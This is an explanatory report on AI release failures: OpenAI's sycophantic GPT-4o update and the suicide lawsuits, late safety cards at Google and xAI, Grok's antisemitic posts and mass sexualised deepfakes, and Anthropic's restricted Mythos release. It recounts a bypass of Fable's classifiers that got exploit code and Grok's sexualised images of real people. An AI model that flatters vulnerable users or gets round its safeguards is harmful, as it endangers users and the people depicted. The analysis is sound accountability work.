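The A/B test was unlikely to catch the model's sycophancy. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train the model, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. Testing more users would only have made the same misleading result more precise. Following the same users for longer might have helped, since people can tire of flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on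 how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI could easily have tested the update for sycophancy directly. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, had an entire section on not being sycophantic. He said OpenAI had trained a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Turning that section into test questions would have taken a few days, while extra months of the existing tests would have added very little. The sycophancy was also common enough for ordinary users to notice within days, so a small test would probably have found it. If, for example, one conversation in 20 contained gross flattery, 60 test conversations would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

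### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, and they finished about 24 hours later, about five days after the release began.

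Public use exposed the problem quickly, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI had released the update to all of them within about a day. If OpenAI had limited it to 1% of users over the weekend, about five million people would have had the new version. That would surely have been enough for the strange answers to start appearing on social media, and the other 99% would never have received them. OpenAI had also not announced the update, so users who noticed ChatGPT suddenly praising them excessively had no particular reason to suspect that the software had changed.

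OpenAI then promised several changes to its release process:

- It would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions.
- It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and give feedback before release.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing by staff.
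- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy.
- It would check more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The first promise matters most because it would have reversed the decision in April, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Users can see whether OpenAI announces an update, but not whether a tester felt uneasy about it or how the company responded. The public knows about the testers' unease in April only because OpenAI chose to disclose it after an embarrassing failure.

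### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had used GPT-4o and died by suicide that April. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, contains seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

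The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and gave him information about methods of suicide. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring systems detected how serious the conversations had become, but that the company let them continue because it put engagement ahead of safety. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would be about whether OpenAI and Altman had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

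OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's death was a tragedy but "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI's argument that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he said he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The company also argued that he had got information about suicide elsewhere and broken its terms of use.

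These are claims by two parties to a lawsuit, and they rely on many of the same chat logs. The 100 referrals are evidence that a safeguard was working. They also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger, which makes it harder to explain why the conversations went on for months. Whether ChatGPT caused the death is a separate question, which is very hard to answer in any individual case.

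The withdrawn update cannot explain Adam's death, because he died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released it. Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old whose father is also suing, died on 2 June, about five weeks after the rollback. The father's suit blames lasting features of GPT-4o, such as its tracking of past conversations, mirroring of users' emotions and affectionate manner. A summary by the father's lawyers, Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, also accuses the company of a strategy of "releasing powerful AI products to the public and learning from what happens", which is a hostile but not inaccurate description of iterative deployment.

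The lawsuits connect these deaths to the hurried launch in May 2024. That connection is weaker than it looks, given what the week of testing was for. The Raines also allege that before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide. If they proved this, it would be more damaging, because the company would have introduced the weakness on purpose rather than missed it in testing.

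### Where the cases stand

At the end of January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Other accounts count 12. Under coordination, one court handles trial preparation for all the cases. The motion for coordination discussed eight of them, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of those eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions or damaged their mental health.

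By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest is from the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, long after OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. Fault had not been decided in any of the suits.

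The parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside those rules. If that argument succeeded, the families would have to rely more on negligence, which requires showing that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, so what it tested and what it knew would matter more.

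In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed another suit against OpenAI, over a murder-suicide, to proceed alongside a similar one in state court (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The ruling was procedural and did not decide fault. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, with many claims resembling those that Meta had recently settled over its social media products. California's November 2026 suit concerns the Hugging Face break-in.

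People may learn more about what OpenAI knew in 2024 from discovery in these cases than from any verdict. In discovery, each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and the coordinated cases will share much of this process. The plaintiffs' lawyers could therefore obtain test results and internal messages that no journalist has seen. But courts can keep such material confidential, and a settlement might mean that the public never reads most of it.

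### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT, along with results for an improved version of GPT-5. The table gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). For the third column, clinicians compared the improved GPT-5's answers with GPT-4o's. For the last two, a program scored how often each version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in difficult test conversations.

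| Sign of distress | Share of users in a week | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o | Earlier GPT-5 | October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.15% is around 1.2 million people and 0.07% is around 560,000. Some people fall into more than one group. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change a lot.

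These figures measure how many ChatGPT users are in distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. With so many users, many would be having suicidal thoughts whatever the chatbot did, and some may have found it helpful. To estimate the harm, an outsider would need to know how often the model answered these people badly. OpenAI reported that bad answers in real use had fallen by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, but not how many there had been before. A 65% fall would still leave a serious problem if one answer in ten had been bad, but a much smaller one if it had been one in 10,000.

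If the October rate also applied in April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, about 750,000 people a week were showing signs of suicidal planning or intent. Hundreds of thousands of them may have talked to the sycophantic update, which tended to validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Nobody has published an estimate of how many were worse off as a result.

The earlier GPT-5's low scores come from deliberately hard cases, and training a model for a particular test tends to raise its score on that test. Still, the rise from 27% to 92% between two versions of the same model suggests that OpenAI could fix much of the problem quickly once it measured it. Over a few months, more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers and rating the model's answers. OpenAI also built a set of difficult long conversations and found that the new model stayed safe more reliably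 in them than its predecessors had.

OpenAI could have done at least some of this work before May 2024. It was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide, so it had foreseen the subject. But the company said in May 2025 that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" to an extent it had not seen even a year earlier. If so, part of the problem came from a kind of use that barely existed when GPT-4o was launched, and no test before the launch could have measured how common it would become. Still, OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance by April 2025 at the latest. It did not add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models until October, 17 months after GPT-4o came out.

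Public use revealed the flattery in three days because millions of people saw it and many found it ridiculous. The failures with vulnerable users took far longer to emerge. Someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot is unlikely to report the dependence as a fault, and may well press the thumbs-up button. Adam Raine's parents learned what he had been discussing with ChatGPT only when they searched his phone after his death.

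## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4: models released before their safety reports

In 2025 Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each released a leading model without a system card and published the card later. The missing card was a small part of a larger problem at xAI.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, wrote that it was by many accounts the best model in the world and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety. Two weeks later, Google still had not published a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises the company had made to the US government and at international summits.

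Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". In the card, Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available. It published the dangerous capabilities report on 28 April and the technical report in June, almost three months after the public could first use the model.

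Google had labelled the March version "experimental" and argued that a model card was not yet due, because experimental releases are meant to collect feedback before a production launch. A card for a model that is still changing does soon go out of date, but a developer can date the card and revise it, as Google did on 9 May. Google also published the first card while the model was still a "preview", so it evidently didn't need to wait for general availability.

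More importantly, the label did not change what people could do with the model. A model that can help someone break into a computer can do so from the first day of public access, whatever its developer calls it. Under Google's reasoning, a company could delay its safety report indefinitely by never declaring a model finished.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed at an international summit in 2024. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race to deploy increasingly powerful AI without proper safeguards" if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

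Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. It confirmed that it had given the institute the model only after the March release. Testing after a release can help a developer fix a model, but it can't inform the decision to release it.

Whether Google broke the 2024 commitments depends partly on how one reads them. They required companies to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did, and to be open about how they did so, but they set no deadline for publishing. The lawmakers asked Google to set such a deadline for its future releases. Google probably followed the wording of its promise more closely than its purpose, because for three weeks anyone deciding whether to rely on the model had almost no information to base that decision on.

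### Grok 4

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers users on the social network X, which Musk also controls. On 8 July 2025 users noticed that Grok was praising Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and singling out people with Jewish surnames. Musk announced the release of a new model, Grok 4, the next day. Over the following days, xAI blamed the posts on faulty code.

It is worrying that xAI released a stronger model before publicly explaining why its existing chatbot had failed so badly. If faulty code was the whole cause, Grok 4 may have been unaffected, but outsiders could not check because xAI published no safety tests with the new model. The company did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether a system card existed.

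Safety researchers at rival companies objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch without any documentation of safety testing "reckless", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Boaz Barak of OpenAI noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, usually published such documents. He also criticised Grok's "companion mode", which he thought amplified the worst existing problems of emotional dependence on chatbots. Fortune pointed out, however, that OpenAI and Google had also released models before publishing their cards. Publishing a card three weeks late is still a smaller failing than publishing none and giving no sign that one is coming.

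xAI published its first model card in August 2025, more than a month after the launch, together with a safety framework. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised the framework more than the card. To guard against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, xAI required a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK, which tests whether a model will lie under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would therefore pass. AI Lab Watch added that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment in any case, so even a much stricter threshold would have offered little protection.

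Devin Kim, who led xAI's research tools, sued the company in June 2026 over his dismissal the previous September. In the complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), Kim alleges that he began studying Grok's political and racial bias in June 2025, before the release, and warned his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, about what he found. He says Ba resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4, and that the antisemitic posts resulted from clumsy instructions meant to counteract a supposed bias in the model. He also says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba failed to follow those directions.

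These are one side's claims in an employment dispute, and Kim's case is stronger if his warnings seem to have come true. But if he is right about the study, xAI had evidence of a closely related fault before 8 July and published none of it.

### The sexualised images of January 2026

In December 2025 xAI gave all users of X a tool for generating and editing images. Anyone could reply to another person's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Users asked it to undress the people in photographs, some of whom were children, or to show them in bikinis or sexual poses.

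The most widely cited figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Grok posted about 4.6 million images on X between 29 December and 8 January. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 and sorted them with the help of AI. CCDH classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all the images gives about 3 million. The same method gives an estimated 23,338 sexualised images that appeared to show children.

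With a sample of 20,000 images, chance alone would move the estimate of 3 million by only about 1% in either direction. The figure for children is much less certain because it is based on only about 100 of those images, so chance alone makes anything from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 plausible. Sorting errors could matter too. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the sampled images as a sexualised child, that would add 20 false cases to those 100, unless a person then checked them.

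The totals also don't measure how many people Grok depicted without their consent. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so some images may show invented adults or users who edited pictures of themselves. A separate analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), supports the general scale. It puts the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. That figure covers nine days and only women, so it is compatible with CCDH's higher total.

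The victims were people whose photographs happened to be on X, whereas most people who encounter a chatbot's faults have chosen to use it. In one case, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, a user had Grok turn a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini.

### What xAI says for its approach

xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and later renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames the users. In a statement reported by Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, the company said that people had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them. It says it now screens every prompt and every finished image, and keeps adjusting its protections as abusers change tactics.

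xAI also defends having fewer restrictions in general. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* reports that, in a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, the company wrote that it had built Grok to answer "without regard to political correctness" and argued that the law would force it to promote the state's views. Many people find chatbots too quick to refuse, and a developer that lets adults discuss contested subjects offers something of value.

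This argument does little to excuse the images, however. On 14 January Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)" (post reproduced in Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). xAI's own policies prohibited sexual images of children. The company had therefore released a tool that violated its own limits on a vast scale, and it was not defending the worst images as free expression.

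It is also hard to accept the claim that users had to work around the safeguards in the first weeks. Virginia's attorney general alleges that xAI published instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent" and stating that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Some users did trade tricks for getting past Grok's limits, but around two-thirds of its public output was sexualised, and expert attackers are unlikely to be responsible for most of that.

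### Was the correction fast?

xAI's claim to have acted promptly can be compared with the dates.

| Date | Days since 29 December | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 0 | X users get a feature for altering real photographs |
| 5 January 2026 | 7 | Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacts X |
| 9 January | 11 | X limits the feature to paying users |
| 14 January | 16 | X announces blocks on showing real people in revealing clothing |
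| 15 January | 17 | 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample are still on X |
| June | more than 150 | WIRED finds dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website |

Newswav gives the dates of the feature and the two restrictions, and RTTNews gives the date of Ofcom's first contact. During the period CCDH studied, Grok posted an average of about 273,000 sexualised images a day, about 2,100 of which appeared to show children. X limited the feature four days after Ofcom first contacted it. If that average rate held, Grok posted about 1.1 million more sexualised images in those four days.

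xAI's first restriction limited image requests to paying users but did not change what Grok would make for them. Virginia complains in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable". xAI took 16 days to introduce a measure aimed at the images themselves, whereas OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering GPT-4o update within about five days. xAI ran the image tool on its own servers, so it could have switched the tool off on any of those 16 days while it built a proper filter.

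The January fix was also incomplete. It covered the Grok account on X, but people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, according to Virginia's complaint. Reuters later found that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when testers said the subjects had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports. In June, guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

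Sixteen days was too long for a fault that was obvious from the first day to anyone who looked at Grok's public posts. No correction could undo the harm already done, and Engadget reports that some images could still be opened at their direct URLs after X had removed the posts.

### The regulators

Malaysia and Indonesia acted by far the fastest, temporarily banning Grok in January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, but in February it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom can therefore examine how X handled illegal images, but not xAI's decision to release the tool.

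On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no finding yet. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026. Its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announces that an EU ban on AI tools that make non-consensual sexual images began to apply on 2 December.

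In the United States, Baltimore sued xAI over these images in March. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that it was the largest city to do so. Oregon and Virginia filed separate suits on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. No court has yet ruled on either state's allegations. SpaceX estimated its legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the documents for its stock market listing, according to Clubic.

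### What a safety report could have prevented

Several laws now require developers to publish safety reports, so it matters what an earlier report would have achieved in these cases. A report can prevent harm if writing it forces a company to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, or if someone who can stop or change the release reads it in time. Otherwise, it only makes the harm easier to see and explain afterwards.

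Releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card mainly limited what outsiders could learn about Google's testing. Nobody has linked a particular injury to the missing card, and if Google did test the model properly, publishing the results on 25 March would probably not have changed the model or made it safer. Publication would still have been worthwhile, because outsiders could have judged the tests while the release was still news.

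A model card for Grok 4 probably wouldn't have prevented the antisemitic posts either. They appeared before the model's release, and xAI and Kim both attributed them to code or instructions placed around the model. Developers can change those at any time without issuing a new card. But if xAI had published Kim's study of bias, readers might have doubted that bad code was the full explanation.

A safety report had the best chance of preventing harm in the case of the image tool. Oregon alleges that xAI released it without adequate red teaming or other safeguards that the state calls standard in the industry. A report with a line for "requests to undress a real person" would have forced xAI to run the test, leave the line blank or invent a result. The test would have taken an afternoon, because the fault was far more common than the one-in-100,000 kind that laboratory testing misses. But xAI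 would still have had to act on the result. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, its safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025.

Vergnolle examined the three annual risk assessments that X had already produced under EU rules and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built the chatbot into its service. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". xAI had also published Grok's permissive instructions, which Virginia's lawyers later quoted in court papers. The assessments and instructions have helped to assign blame, but they did not protect the people in the photographs.

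## Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6: release to selected users first

Three months after xAI gave every user of X an image tool with weak safeguards, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations because it was far better at breaking into software than any of the company's earlier models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in a similar way in June 2026, but at the US government's request.

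### The findings Anthropic cited

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put the model in a container cut off from the internet, with a program's source code, and asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses and wrote a report. Another copy of the model then judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old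 flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Finding flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers, but Anthropic was more worried about exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's skill at writing them as a primary reason for the limited release. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to write exploits. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning,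 so other developers could expect their own models to acquire it.

Outsiders had to take much of this on trust, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic could not safely describe them. Instead it published cryptographic hashes, so that once it releases a report, anyone can check that it matches the hash from April. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic extrapolated from this to thousands of other flaws, but it was sending reviewers the ones that looked most severe, so the sample may not represent the rest. Carlini and colleagues thought one of the discoveries Anthropic publicised, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

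However, outside tests support the main claim. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier models and significantly better at multi-step simulated attacks. The model could not yet reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits.

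### Who got access in April

Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that the companies gave priority to businesses the internet depends on and to maintainers of widely used open-source software.

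The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

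By 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended the project to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining.

### The commitment Anthropic had dropped

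Six weeks before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its protections fell behind its models' abilities. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and relies more on disclosure and argument. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", rules for Risk Reports and their external review, and an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

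Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. According to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), it also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

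In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited the old policy with modestly strengthening safeguards at Anthropic and encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But he thought Anthropic was now "basically giving up on hard commitments and barriers to releasing models" and would rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to the company itself.

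Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, a valuable product, after dropping the old commitment, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this reading. But its next decision shows why a fixed rule would have been useful. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release of models with such abilities would need highly robust safeguards that it had "yet to develop". On 9 June it released a model of the same class to everyone and called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

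These statements do not quite contradict each other. Anthropic had said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and it settled for strong but imprecise ones that blocked many harmless requests. That may well have been a sensible compromise, but if Anthropic had published a threshold in advance, outsiders could have checked the decision against it.

### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

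The June model came in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners.

Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all customers' traffic for 30 days to look for misuse. An outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

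On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both versions for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both off for everyone. The order was a binding export control, and according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the United States was not previously known to have used its export control powers this way.

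The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes this as a workaround that gave users the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls it a narrow bypass and argues that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

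*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. But Anthropic ran the test itself and badly wanted to make its product available again.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

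By November, offering separate public and restricted versions had become a normal part of Anthropic's product line. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) sets the same price for both, about a third of what Mythos Preview had cost. Fable is open to all users, while Mythos requires approval. Approval had also become easier to get. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work, including work that defenders need to do. Since 6 October, people who do cybersecurity work have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

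| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None; the US government takes part in the review |

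An independent researcher can apply for the lowest tier with a passport, though they may also need a selfie, and may get an answer in two days. Organisations must confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage at every tier, and can withdraw access if it sees a violation. Within six months, the company had gone from about 50 chosen partners to a standing application process.

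### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told staff on 24 June that the government wanted the model to go to a short list of partners first and would be "approving access customer by customer". Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

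The request had little legal basis. OpenAI linked it to an executive order of 2 June, in which President Trump told agencies to build a framework for vetting models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework did not exist yet and that the order called only for voluntary review. The Decoder questioned how voluntary the review was. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but the government had forced its main competitor to turn off two models 12 days earlier.

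OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI assessed the strongest version, Sol, as below the "Critical" level of hacking ability. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

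The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI then announced that the restrictions would end and made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* notes that each week of delay gave rivals a chance to win OpenAI's customers. Thirteen days is too short for defenders to fix much, so the main benefit of the delay was more time for testing, but the government could have tested GPT-5.6 for two weeks without also choosing who could buy it. OpenAI did not disclose which organisations were on the list, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, so outsiders could not judge whether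 the choices were fair.

### What defenders gain from a head start

Carlini and colleagues compare models like Mythos with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now depend on them. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to favour defenders eventually too, because defenders can fix code before they ship it. They warn that attackers could have the advantage first if developers release such models carelessly. Giving defenders early access is meant to shorten that period.

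Releasing a model to selected users first works only if people fix the flaws it finds. In April, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. By June, Anthropic considered the bottleneck to be checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. CyberScoop cites a report in which three security organisations warned that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term.

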